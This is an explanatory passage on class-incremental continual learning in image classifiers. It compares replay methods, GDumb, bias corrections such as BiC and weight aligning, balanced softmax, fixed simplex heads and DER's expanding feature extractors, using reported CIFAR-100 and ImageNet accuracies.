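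Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias therefore generated features instead of pixels. They trained the early layers on CIFAR-10, froze them, and replayed imitations of these layers' outputs through the rest of the network. They also made four other changes:

- The classifier and the generator share layers.
- The generator can produce examples of a chosen class.
- It switches off a different set of units for each class or step.
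- The old network labels each imitation with probabilities instead of a single class.

Replaying features made the largest difference, but no single change matched the full method. Combined with synaptic intelligence, the method reached 34.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental setting, which is below joint training.

The layers that produce the features must stay frozen, because if they changed, imitated features would become outdated, just as stored features would. Freezing them also means the network will probably struggle to learn images unlike those used for pretraining, a limitation that van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias acknowledge.

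### GDumb: training on the memory alone

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania used GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", to test how much a network that stores 2,000 old images gains from everything else it has learned. GDumb fills its memory with images as they arrive. When the memory is full and a new class appears, each new image replaces a random image from the largest class, until the classes are balanced. Whenever someone needs a classifier, GDumb trains a new network from scratch on only the images in memory, so the network has no earlier learning to forget.

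In many settings this beat methods designed to prevent forgetting, but the outcome depended heavily on the rules:

| Setting | Measure | GDumb | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 stored images, other images used only once | Final | 61.3% | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 steps, 2,000 stored images | Average incremental | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 steps, 2,000 stored images | Final | 24.1% | 42.9% |
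| CIFAR-100, 50 classes first, then one at a time, 20 stored images per class | Average incremental | 58.4% | 44.2% |

In the first setting, the other methods could use each new image only once unless they stored it, while GDumb could train on its stored images many times. When iCaRL could train repeatedly on all the new images, it did much better than GDumb.

The last row is harder to interpret. Both CIFAR-100 settings end with 100 classes and 2,000 stored images, so a network trained from scratch on those images should finish at about 24% in either. An average of 58.4% across the steps seems implausibly high with only 20 images per class. It would make more sense if GDumb had started from the network trained on all the data for the first 50 classes, rather than learning from the stored images alone.

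GDumb is still a useful check, because a method that scores lower with the same memory has gained nothing from the images it did not store. However, GDumb does not show that those images are worthless. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), which proposes another simple baseline, points out that GDumb does not use them.

Bobiev and colleagues compared GDumb with experience replay under more equal conditions. Both used the same frozen feature extractor, pretrained on ImageNet, and learned CIFAR-100 in ten steps. Replay corrected for its bias towards new classes and ended each round of training when the loss on held-out images stopped improving. A third method trained a separate small classifier for each step, using new and stored images, and then froze it.

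| Stored images | GDumb | Experience replay | Separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23.8% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | 39.9% | 49.0% | 63.5% |
| 2,000 | 48.7% | 54.7% | 65.8% |

Here, learning from all the new images clearly helped, especially when the memory was small. GDumb's accuracy changed least when the number of steps varied, because it depends only on what is in the memory at the end.

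### Privacy, storage and computation

All these methods except generative replay require permission to keep old data. *FETCH* (2024) lists licensing, privacy and storage space as drawbacks of GDumb. It saves space by compressing the examples with the help of a fixed, pretrained encoder and retraining only the head, but compression does not help if the data must be deleted.

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, argue that neither privacy nor storage justifies the usual small memory. If a law or policy requires deletion, a learner cannot choose 20 images per class to keep. Even deleting the images may not protect privacy, because researchers have reconstructed many training images from a trained network alone. This is a good argument against treating a method as private just because it stores no images, but it does not show that keeping the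 originals is equally risky. Some organisations also have no right to keep them.

The argument about cost is stronger. At cloud prices of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing iCaRL's CIFAR-100 exemplars costs about 0.02 cents, while training costs about $8. For the full ImageNet, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues estimate 66 cents for storage and $500 for training. They therefore let every method store all the old data but limited how much computation each could use. Three of them had created GDumb, which they now cite as a method that performs well only because its computation isn't limited.

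In the main experiment, a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes learned 1,000 more in 20 steps. Each step added 60,000 images and allowed 400 updates on batches of 1,500, enough to process 600,000 images. By the last step, this was a quarter of the 2.4 million images in storage. Methods that needed extra computation got fewer updates.

Plain replay, with an equal number of images from each class, averaged 64.9% over the steps, compared with 64.0% for the best distillation method. On landmark photographs ordered by upload date, the figures were 35.7% and 26.4%. Methods that use computation to choose which images to replay did worse than random sampling. Corrections to the output layer added almost no computation, but none consistently beat plain replay.

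The comparison is slightly unfair to distillation, which got 267 updates instead of 400. By the paper's estimate, running a network forward takes half as much computation as the backward pass that computes the gradients. A normal update therefore takes three units and distillation adds one, so distillation should have had 300 updates. The shortfall might explain a gap of 0.9 points, but probably not one of 9.3. On the landmarks, the gap in final accuracy fell from 11.4 points to 3.9 when the budget rose from 40 updates per step to 400, so distillation falls furthest behind when computation is scarce.

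Rebuffi and colleagues designed iCaRL for learners that cannot keep all their data, so this does not refute it. It does mean that we can infer little from results with 20 images per class about an organisation that can store all its data but cannot afford to retrain on it.

Replay has similar drawbacks for language models. The system in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) can keep an almost unlimited amount of old text on disk, but if half of the training data is replayed, each update takes twice as much computation. In an experiment in *Forget Forgetting* (2025), a language model learned eight tasks in turn. Fine-tuning without replay took about 137 minutes and gave an average score of 0.35. Replay with the smallest memory took about 315 minutes and scored 0.33. With four times as much memory, it took about 449 minutes and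 scored 0.38, slightly below the 0.40 reached with an intermediate size.

### Some old classes suffer more than others

Keeping the same number of exemplars for every old class does not protect them all equally. In *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 50 CIFAR-100 classes and then added the other 50 in groups, keeping 20 exemplars per class. Joint training gave the first 50 classes fairly similar accuracies, but after incremental training some had lost far more accuracy than others. This happened with plain replay, iCaRL and two other methods.

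Xu and colleagues suspected that a network is more likely to forget old classes that resemble the new ones. For example, a network that has learned "male" and "dog" and then learns "female" would be more likely to forget "male" than "dog". To measure resemblance, they ran images of the new classes through the network before training it on them, and recorded the average logit for each old class. This average had a correlation of about 0.6 with later forgetting.

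Adding a loss that pushes the features of new images away from those of the most similar old classes improved LUCIR, a replay method that uses distillation. Average incremental accuracy rose from 55.7% to 58.2% with five exemplars per class, but only from 68.6% to 69.1% with 40. Pushing new classes away from randomly chosen old ones made the results worse, which supports the idea that resemblance between classes matters.

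Resemblance is only part of the explanation, however. In *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026) found uneven forgetting at every step of a wide range of experiments. In 12% of the steps, the network largely forgot one old class but recognized another slightly more accurately than when it first learned that class. The resemblance measure tracked forgetting moderately well at the second step, but by the third its average correlation with forgetting was only 0.25 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs.

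They looked instead at the gradients in the output layer during training and measured three sources of interference for each old class:

- the difference between the gradient from the class's exemplars and the gradient from all its original images
- the same difference for the other old classes
- the gradient that images of new classes produce on the old class's output weights

Together, these measurements reliably predicted which classes the network would forget most. The first was the strongest predictor, so the network forgets a class most when its exemplars are a poor guide to how the network should change. The first also tended to be large where the third was large, and controlled experiments suggest that interference from new classes makes the exemplars less representative. All of this requires the original images, so an incremental learner could not use the measurements directly to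 decide which classes need more exemplars.

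## BiC and weight aligning: correcting an output layer that favours new classes

Replay adds stored images of old classes to the training data, but only a few per class. In the last of iCaRL's ten steps on CIFAR-100, each of the 90 old classes has about 22 training images, while each of the ten new classes has 500. The stored images therefore only weakly counter the training updates that push down the old classes' logits.

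The gradient changes a class's bias in proportion to p_k − y_k, so the bias settles only when the average probability the network gives the class matches the class's share of the training images. Each new class makes up 7.1% of those images and each old class 0.3%. In a balanced test, every class makes up 1%, so a network that fits the training mixture well predicts new classes too often when an image is ambiguous. Lesort and colleagues also found longer weight vectors for the newest classes, which tend to have the same effect as larger biases if the features cannot be negative. The resulting tendency to predict the latest classes is called recency bias, and Masana and colleagues attribute it mainly to the imbalance in the training images.

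### BiC: two numbers fitted to held-out images

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, suspected that most of the damage was in the output layer, because each class has its own weights there, while all classes share the feature extractor. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes, with 2,000 exemplars and distillation. Retraining only the output layer on all the training images then raised final accuracy from 40.3% to 60.9%. Kim and Han later ran the same test on ImageNet and found almost the same gain.

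Their method, bias correction (BiC), tries to get this gain without the old images that an incremental learner has discarded:

1. Set aside a tenth of the exemplars and an equal number of images of each new class.
2. Train the whole network on the remaining images, with cross-entropy and distillation.
3. Freeze the network, keep the old classes' logits as they are, and replace each new class's logit with α × logit + β. Choose α and β to minimise the cross-entropy on the images set aside.

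Suppose the network knows cats and dogs and has just learned horses and sheep, and the third stage gives α = 0.8 and β = −1:

| Photograph | Logits | Cat (old) | Dog (old) | Horse (new) | Sheep (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Before | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cat | After | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Horse | Before | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Horse | After | 1 | 0 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

The network first classifies the cat as a horse. After the correction, it classifies both photographs correctly. As long as α is positive, the correction preserves the ranking within the old classes and within the new classes, so it can only change a prediction from a class in one group to a class in the other.

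The correction has only two parameters, so a few images are enough to fit it. In the last step of the CIFAR-100 experiment, each old class has 25 exemplars. Two or three are set aside for the correction, and the network trains on the rest. BiC reached 56.7% accuracy, which closed about four fifths of the gap between the uncorrected head and the retrained one. Setting aside more images lowered accuracy, to 51.2% when 40% of the exemplars were used for the correction, because the feature extractor then had fewer old images to learn from.

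The images used to fit the correction have to be held out from training because a network trains on its exemplars so many times that it scores them better than other images of the same classes. Larue (2026), in *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route*, tested a correction without holding images out. In a network that had learned CIFAR-100 in ten steps with 200 stored images, almost every stored image got its highest score from a class in the right step, but only 42.8% of test images did. Fitting an offset for each step to the stored images lowered final accuracy from 41.7% to 29.9%.

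BiC helped most when there were many classes. On small problems such as CIFAR-100, it performed about as well as iCaRL and EEIL, a method that ends each step with extra training on a balanced set. The table gives accuracy after the last of ten steps. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores.

| Data | Stored images | BiC | EEIL | iCaRL |
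|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 20,000 | 73.2% | 52.0% | 44.0% |
| Celebrity faces, 10,000 people | 50,000 | 88.0% | – | 65.6% |

Wu and colleagues argue that this happens because an old class is more likely to closely resemble a new one as the number of classes grows. Both might be breeds of dog, for example. The boundary between two similar classes runs through a crowded part of the feature space, so even a small shift in favour of the new class misclassifies many images. The paper's ImageNet figures for the other methods are estimates read from graphs in the original papers.

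### Weight aligning: a correction without held-out images

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, get their correction from the weights themselves. After the first step, when the training data are still balanced, all the weight vectors have roughly the same length. After every later step, the new classes' vectors are much longer. Weight aligning removes this difference once training has finished:

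γ = average length of old weight vectors / average length of new weight vectors

Weight aligning multiplies the weight vector of every new class by γ. This is the same as BiC with α = γ and β = 0, but calculating γ requires no images.

In the earlier example of a head learning class C, the old classes' weight vectors had length 1.47 after five updates and C's had length 1.99, so γ is 1.47 / 1.99 = 0.74.

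| Input | Logit for A | Logit for C | Logit for C after aligning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, features (1, 0), class A | 1.30 | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| New, features (1, 1), class C | 0.59 | 2.82 | 2.09 |

The network now classifies both inputs correctly.

Aligning changes only the average length, so one new class can still have a longer vector than another. Giving every class a vector of length one after training worked less well, which suggests that the differences within a group are useful. A vector's length also doesn't reliably indicate the size of its logits, because large negative weights make the vector longer but lower the logit when features are never negative. The researchers therefore kept all head weights positive during training, which improved the results on 100 ImageNet classes.

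On CIFAR-100, learned in five steps with 2,000 exemplars, weight aligning improved accuracy much more for a network trained with distillation than for one trained without it. The table gives final accuracy. Joint training reached 70.1%.

| Training | Without aligning | With aligning |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| Cross-entropy and distillation | 42.9% | 59.2% |

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, weight aligning reached a final top-5 accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 73.2% for BiC and 89.1% for joint training. Zhao and colleagues attribute weight aligning's lead over BiC to training on every exemplar, whereas BiC sets some aside. This can't be the whole explanation, because BiC sets aside the same share on the 100-class version, where it scored 84.4% and weight aligning 84.1%.

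They also tried scaling the weight vectors to length one throughout training, with distillation, but this reached only 46.0%. They argue that if the head cannot grow longer vectors for the new classes, training shifts the features to favour those classes instead, which is harder to undo because all classes share the feature extractor. That would fit the experiments of Lesort and colleagues, where the same restriction worked well with frozen features, which could not shift towards the new classes.

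### Why distillation does not remove the bias

Without weight aligning, distillation, which is meant to protect old classes, barely changed the network's final accuracy. Zhao and colleagues sorted the mistakes on 8,000 test images of old classes. Adding distillation reduced confusion between old classes from 1,333 images to 1,012, but the number of old-class images that the network assigned to new classes rose from 4,027 to 4,314. The network had become better at telling old classes apart, but this showed in its accuracy only after weight aligning removed the new classes' scoring advantage.

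The loss function permits this because distillation here compares the old classes' probabilities in a softmax that leaves out the new classes. Lowering all the old logits by the same amount does not change these probabilities, even if a new class then gets the highest score. The same is true with a separate softmax for each step.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking softmax in incremental learning*, identify this missing constraint, which they call non-identifiability, as a key weakness of softmax distillation. They propose additional loss terms that change when all the logits shift together, and a distillation loss that imbalanced weights do not distort. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, their methods raised the average accuracy of Learning without Forgetting by 11.8% and reduced its average forgetting by 16.5%. iCaRL's loss already changes when all the logits shift together, because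 it compares each sigmoid output with its own target.

### Preventing the bias during training

BiC and weight aligning let the bias develop and then correct it. Two other approaches change the softmax so that less of it develops.

*Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, by Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019), introduced a method known as LUCIR, whose head, like the CosLayer of Lesort and colleagues, uses only the angle:

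logit = η × cosine of the angle between features and weight vector

The network learns the scale η. Without it, every logit would lie between −1 and 1, so with 100 classes the correct one could never get a probability above 7%, however well the features fitted. LUCIR also penalises changes in the features of old classes and adds a loss that keeps a margin between old and new classes. Hou and colleagues added the margin because new weight vectors often lie close to old ones, and giving the vectors equal lengths does not separate them.

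A cosine head removes only the part of the bias that comes from length. *DLER* (2026) examined the rest in networks that learn from a continuous stream of images, using CIFAR-100 in two steps of 50 classes. It reports that most of the bias was in the angles and that the lengths helped old classes. When a network trained with cosine logits was tested with ordinary ones, its overall accuracy rose, mostly because of gains on old classes. The paper therefore uses cosine logits for new images and ordinary logits for replayed ones.

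Balanced softmax corrects for the number of training images directly. Jodelet, Liu and Murata (2021), in *Balanced softmax cross-entropy for incremental learning with and without memory*, took it from research on unbalanced datasets. During training, it multiplies each class's exponential by n_k, the number of training images in that class:

probability of class k = n_k e^(z_k) / sum of n_j e^(z_j) over all classes j

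This is an ordinary softmax with the logarithm of each class's image count added to that class's logit. With 22 images per old class and 500 per new one, the amount added is about 3.1 larger for new classes than for old ones. At test time the network uses the plain logits.

Suppose an image resembles an old and a new class equally, and both have a logit of 2. Balanced softmax gives the new class a probability of 0.96 and the old one 0.04, matching how often each occurs in training, so the network doesn't have to learn a larger bias for the new class. If the image belongs to the new class, the gradient lowering the old class's logit has a size of 0.04, compared with 0.5 under ordinary softmax. If it belongs to the old class, the gradient raising that logit has a size of 0.96. At test time the logarithms aren't added, so both classes have a probability of 0.5.

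The table gives average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the network first learns 50 classes and then the other 50 in a varying number of steps, with 20 exemplars per class. The first row is the network before BiC adds its correction.

| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax with distillation | 43.8% | 37.0% | 30.6% |
| BiC | 59.4% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Balanced softmax with distillation | 62.2% | 58.3% | 52.1% |
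| LUCIR | 63.4% | 60.9% | 57.1% |
| LUCIR with balanced softmax | 64.8% | 62.4% | 58.4% |

The BiC figures come from another paper, so small differences from the other rows mean little. LUCIR's lead is also partly due to its additional loss terms. Balanced softmax still improves LUCIR, which suggests that the cosine head does not remove all of the bias towards new classes.

### Correcting the bias without exemplars

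If the network keeps no old images, every old class has a count of zero and drops out of the balanced softmax. The new classes then train only against each other. Jodelet and colleagues tested this with LUCIR on 100 ImageNet classes, starting with 50. After five more steps, the network recognised 79.4% of the images from the first 50 classes but only 4.6% of those from the rest. With ordinary softmax, accuracy on the first 50 classes was 29.8%.

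Their solution is to pretend that a few old images exist. On CIFAR-100, they set the count to 1 for each old class and 500 for each new class. LUCIR then averaged 59.4% over the five-step sequence, compared with 54.7% when the old count was zero and 43.7% with ordinary softmax. But a classifier that froze its features after the first 50 classes and compared images with class averages scored 59.8%, so the corrected network had gained little from continuing to train its features.

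BiC needs old images to fit α and β. Slim, Belouadah and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory*, fit these parameters on other datasets, for which they keep validation images, and use the averages on the target dataset. They use a separate α and β for the classes of each earlier step because forgetting is uneven. In LUCIR without exemplars, for instance, average scores rose steadily from the earliest classes to the latest. Ten steps require storing only 108 numbers, and accuracy improved in almost every configuration they tried. The method assumes that the bias develops similarly in different datasets, which is more plausible when the steps are of similar size and the network is the same.

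### Heads with a fixed geometry

Another approach is to fix the weight vectors before training begins, so that new classes cannot gain an advantage from longer vectors and old vectors don't have to move to make room. Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental Learning with Pre-allocated Fixed Classifiers*, arrange the vectors as a regular simplex, with equal lengths and the same angle between every pair. For K classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(K − 1), so three vectors are 120 degrees apart and 100 vectors are about 90.6 degrees apart. The feature extractor is trained to produce features that point towards the vector for each image's class.

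A simplex of K vectors needs at least K − 1 features, so a network with 512 features has room for 513 classes. The designer can reserve all 513 outputs from the start, so that the outputs for future classes are included in the loss from the first step. Training on each early image lowers their logits, and the network learns to keep those directions free.

Fixing the head made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 learned in five steps, even when few old images were stored. With 5,600 stored images, the fixed head reached 51.77% and an ordinary growing head reached 51.76%. With 1,400, both reached 33.8%. On Permuted MNIST, the fixed head did much better with only 100 stored images (81.4% compared with 64.2%), but its lead was about one point with 1,100. The fixed head was also less affected by unused outputs, losing less than half a point when 1,000 outputs were reserved for the 100 CIFAR classes,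 compared with three points for a trainable head.

Reserving outputs therefore gives a new class a place in the output layer, but it doesn't supply old images or stop the feature extractor from turning their features towards new classes' vectors.

Later designs draw on a phenomenon called neural collapse. *Neural Collapse Terminus* (2023) describes three changes late in training. The features of each class shrink towards their average, the class averages form a simplex around their common centre, and each weight vector lines up with its class's average. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) proves that a fixed simplex head leads to this arrangement even when some classes have far more images than others. The proof assumes that the features of the training images can take any suitable value. It does not cover where the features of unseen images will end up, which is the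 main difficulty when a class has only a few exemplars.

*Neural Collapse Inspired Feature-Classifier Alignment for Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2023) fixes vectors for all present and future classes at once. *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse* (2025) objects that the total number of classes is rarely known. Its method, ProNC, starts with a simplex for the first step's classes and adds vectors as new classes arrive. The method in *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) also adds vectors this way. Growing the simplex changes the angles between old vectors, but only slightly when there are many classes. Going from 90 classes to 100 narrows the angle by less than a tenth of a degree.

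The network in which Larue found the misleading exemplars used ProNC. It classified 85.5% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly when given the step each image came from, but only 41.7% without this information. The vectors in its head have equal length and equal spacing, so the bias towards the wrong steps must come from how the features of test images are distributed around the vectors, not from the head's layout. Larue's correction adds a second score to the ordinary one, based on the image's distance from the estimated current centre of each class, relative to that class's spread. This raised accuracy from 41.7% to 49.7% without retraining.

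### Does correcting the head only treat a symptom?

Mittal, Galesso and Brox (2021), in *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning*, object that these corrections concentrate on the last layer although forgetting affects the whole network. The BiC experiments support this objection. Even a head retrained on all the data reached only 60.9% on CIFAR-100, while joint training of a similar 32-layer network reached 70.1% in the weight aligning experiments. Correcting the head while leaving the features unchanged cannot close this gap of about nine points.

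Mittal and colleagues found that some of this loss begins before any new class arrives. They trained networks on the first 50 CIFAR-100 classes for between 100 and 500 passes through the data and then added the rest in five steps. Longer initial training made the network overfit, and average incremental accuracy fell from 65.4% to 62.9%. Stronger random alterations of the training images raised accuracy from 66.4% to 71.7% and narrowed the gap between joint training and a retrained head from 9.7 points to 6.7.

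Label smoothing, which spreads a little of each label's probability over the other classes, widened that gap to 12.8 points. The researchers attribute this to the way label smoothing tends to place all classes at equal distances, which erases the information that a cat resembles a dog more than a lorry. A simplex head imposes equal distances by design, so it may have the same drawback, although ProNC's results show that such a head can compete with other replay methods.

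Their own method addresses the cause of the imbalance. New images pass through a softmax that contains only the new classes, so they cannot lower the old classes' scores. A small set with the same number of images from each class passes through a softmax over all classes, which teaches the network to distinguish old classes from new ones. They also lower the learning rate after the first step. The table gives average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 with distillation.

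| Softmax for new images | Usual learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| New classes only | 60.9% | 64.8% |

With both changes, most of the difference in length between old and new weight vectors disappeared without a separate correction.

*Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that a single correction for all new classes also cannot fix uneven forgetting among the old ones. BiC never changes which old class scores highest, so it cannot resolve confusion between classes from different earlier steps.

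In *What Must Replay Preserve?*, Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such damage an offset for each step can repair. They studied replay with stored logits, as in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*. When they stopped matching the scores of classes learned after an exemplar was stored, accuracy fell sharply, but the offset recovered most of the loss. When they swapped the stored scores among the wrong classes, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and was still 4.0 points lower after the offset. An offset can restore the balance between steps, but it can't recover lost information about which classes resemble each other.

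Correcting the head is still useful, although these findings limit what it can achieve. In the BiC experiment, a two-parameter correction recovered 16 points of accuracy, and weight aligning recovered a similar amount without using any data. Mittal and colleagues themselves use a cosine head in their full method. Corrections brought no consistent benefit when Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues stored all the old data and replayed every class equally, but that left little imbalance to correct.

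The head still matters in newer systems that adapt a large pretrained network by training small additions to it. *STABLE* (2026) compared three such methods using the usual trained head and one based on class averages. On ImageNet-R in 100 steps, switching to class averages raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 68.6% for one method, from 27.4% to 70.4% for another and from 38.9% to 72.5% for the third. On CIFAR-100 in 50 steps, the gains were smaller, between 18 and 27 points.

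## DER: growing the feature extractor with each group of classes

Correcting the head cannot restore features that later training has overwritten. Yan, Xie and He (2021), in *DER*, prevent the overwriting by giving each group of classes its own feature extractor and never changing it afterwards. DER stands for dynamically expandable representation. (Dark experience replay, which stores logits with its exemplars, has the same initials but is a different method.)

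The idea goes back to *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), which proposes adding a new network for each task, freezing the old ones and feeding their intermediate features into the new one. The paper applies this mainly to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Most later methods of this kind need each input's task to be specified. DER doesn't, because a single head uses the features of all the extractors together.

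### How DER adds a group of classes

1. Freeze all the existing feature extractors.
2. Add a new extractor, starting from the weights of the latest one.
3. Join the features of all the extractors into one long vector and enlarge the head to match. The old classes keep their weights for the old features, and the other weights start at random values.
4. Train the new extractor and the head on the new images and the exemplars, then prune the new extractor.
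5. Reset the head and retrain it on a set with the same number of images from each class.

Suppose the first extractor gives a photograph of a cat the features (2, 1), and a second one, added for horses and sheep, gives it (0, 3). The head receives (2, 1, 0, 3). Training can change the last two numbers but not the first two, so the old features can't drift. Forgetting can still occur in the head, so DER needs exemplars and the rebalancing in the fifth stage.

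During the fourth stage, a temporary second head receives only the new features. It has one output for each new class and one more for all the old classes together, or 11 outputs when a step adds ten classes. In the earlier example of coloured squares and circles, a second extractor that learned only colour could not separate the new red circles from the stored red squares, so the extra output would penalise it.

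To prune the extractor, DER multiplies each of its channels (the separate feature maps within a layer) by a mask:

mask = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × a))

Training adjusts a for each channel, while s rises during every pass through the data. As s goes from 0.1 to 10, the mask rises from 0.51 to 0.99 if a is 0.5, but falls from 0.49 to 0.01 if a is −0.5, in which case DER can remove the channel. An additional loss term rewards using fewer weights. Removing half the channels in every layer removes about three quarters of the weights, because each weight connects a channel in one layer to a channel in the next.

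### How fast the network grows

An ordinary head gains one weight vector per class. In DER, the existing weight vectors also get longer, because every step adds features. Yan and colleagues mainly used ResNet-18, a network with 11.2 million parameters and 512 features. Without pruning, ten steps of ten classes give these sizes:

| After step | Parameters in the extractors | Features | Classes | Weights in the head |
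|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 million | 512 | 10 | 5,120 |
| 2 | 22.4 million | 1,024 | 20 | 20,480 |
| 5 | 56 million | 2,560 | 50 | 128,000 |
| 10 | 112 million | 5,120 | 100 | 512,000 |

The head grows with the square of the number of steps and ends up ten times as large as an ordinary head for 100 classes. It still accounts for less than half a percent of the parameters, so nearly all of them are in the extractors.

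The paper reports an average size over the ten steps of 61.6 million parameters without pruning and 4.96 million with it. If all the pruned extractors were the same size, each would have about 0.9 million parameters and the final network about 9 million, fewer than a single unpruned ResNet-18.

### Results

The table gives average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100, learned in equal steps with 2,000 exemplars.

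| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 71.1% | 65.3% | 61.2% | 56.1% |
| BiC | 73.1% | 68.8% | 66.5% | 62.1% |
| Weight aligning | 72.8% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 64.3% |
| DER, pruned | 75.6% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 72.1% |
| DER, unpruned | 76.8% | 75.4% | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Joint training | 80.4% | 80.4% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

DER's advantage grows with the number of steps. After 50 steps, its final accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method. Pruning reduces accuracy only slightly.

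Most of the improvement comes from the added extractors. In the ten-step experiment without pruning, they raised final accuracy from 40.8% to 63.1%, and the temporary head raised it to 65.3%. The main head no longer limits accuracy much. Training it on all the old data, which an incremental learner could not do, would have raised the pruned network's average accuracy from 74.6% to only 76.1%. The remaining gap of about four points to joint training must come mostly from the features.

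Yan and colleagues also measured how accurately a head trained on all the data could use the features to separate the classes within each group. On average, later steps raised this accuracy by 1.4 points in DER but lowered it by 4.1 points in iCaRL and 3.4 in BiC. DER freezes its old features, so a large loss was unlikely, but the gain shows that extractors trained for new classes can also help with old ones.

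The advantage was smaller on ImageNet. The table gives final top-5 accuracy after ten steps, with 2,000 exemplars for 100 classes and 20,000 for 1,000 classes. The joint training result for 1,000 classes is the one reported with weight aligning.

| Method | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 63.8% | 44.0% |
| BiC | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| Weight aligning | 84.1% | 81.1% |
| DER, pruned | 88.4% | 81.9% |
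| DER, unpruned | 87.5% | 82.9% |
| Joint training | 95.1% | 89.1% |

With 1,000 classes, pruned DER beat weight aligning by only 0.8 points in top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring. When only the highest-scoring class counted, the lead was 3.0 points (58.6% compared with 55.6%). Yan and colleagues suggest that top-5 accuracy hides some forgetting because it counts slightly wrong predictions as correct.

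### Should the memory hold networks or images?

The memory that DER uses for old extractors could hold old images instead. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, calculated how many. ResNet-32, the smaller network that most researchers use for CIFAR-100, has 463,504 parameters of 4 bytes each. An image takes up 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 bytes, so one network needs as much memory as

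463,504 × 4 / 3,072 ≈ 603 images

After ten steps, DER stores nine more networks than iCaRL. To equalise memory, iCaRL should therefore have 7,431 exemplars instead of 2,000.

The table gives final accuracy. Every method has 2,000 exemplars in the first column, which comes from the later survey by Zhou and colleagues, and as much memory as DER in the other columns. On ImageNet-100, the network learned 50 classes first and then five per step. MEMO is a variant of DER that duplicates only part of the network.

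| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 steps, usual rules | CIFAR-100, 10 steps | CIFAR-100, 20 steps | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 41.0% | 55.6% | 58.8% | 51.3% | 39.4% |
| iCaRL | 49.5% | 58.5% | 59.2% | 57.3% | 41.3% |
| Weight aligning | 52.3% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 58.0% | 43.2% |
| DER | 58.6% | 60.3% | 57.3% | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| MEMO | 58.5% | 62.0% | 62.6% | 71.5% | 57.4% |

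When classes are added in ten steps, DER's lead over iCaRL shrinks from 9.1 points to 1.7 if both methods use equal memory. Even this lead is uncertain, because the training conditions probably differed between the two comparisons. DER's score rose by 1.7 points from one to the other, although its networks and exemplars stayed the same.

With 20 steps, DER performs worse than plain replay. If the replay methods use the memory taken up by DER's 19 extra networks to store more images, they can bring their total to 13,466, more than a quarter of the training set.

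Using the memory for extra images instead of extra networks helps less on ImageNet because its images are much larger. A ResNet-18 takes up as much memory as 297 uncompressed photographs, so the memory for nine extra networks would hold only 2,672 photographs on top of the usual 20,000. This explains why DER keeps a large lead there, but the size of the lead is doubtful because weight aligning scored 43.2% in this comparison and 55.6% in the results of Yan and colleagues, who allowed it fewer exemplars.

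The result also depends on the total memory limit. When Zhou and colleagues set it at 7.6 megabytes on CIFAR-100, enough for one ResNet-32 and 2,000 images, DER had to use tiny networks with two convolutional layers and did worse than the replay methods. At 12.4 megabytes, DER could use larger networks and did better than they did.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to DER because they count its unpruned networks. In a separate test with ResNet-32, Yan and colleagues pruned DER to an average of 0.52 million parameters, close to the 0.46 million of the other methods. With the same exemplar budget, its accuracy averaged 69.4% over ten steps and 68.8% over 20, compared with 67.3% and 64.3% for weight aligning. DER needs more memory while it trains a new extractor, because it prunes only afterwards, but the test shows that its advantage doesn't depend entirely on storing a much larger network.

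Comparing methods at equal memory is also not always appropriate. An organisation that is not allowed to keep more old images cannot use the memory saved by storing fewer networks for extra exemplars. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues argue that computation matters more where storage is cheap. By the tenth step, every training image passes through nine frozen extractors as well as the new one. By their estimate of the computation in each pass, an unpruned update then takes four times as much computation as one in plain replay.

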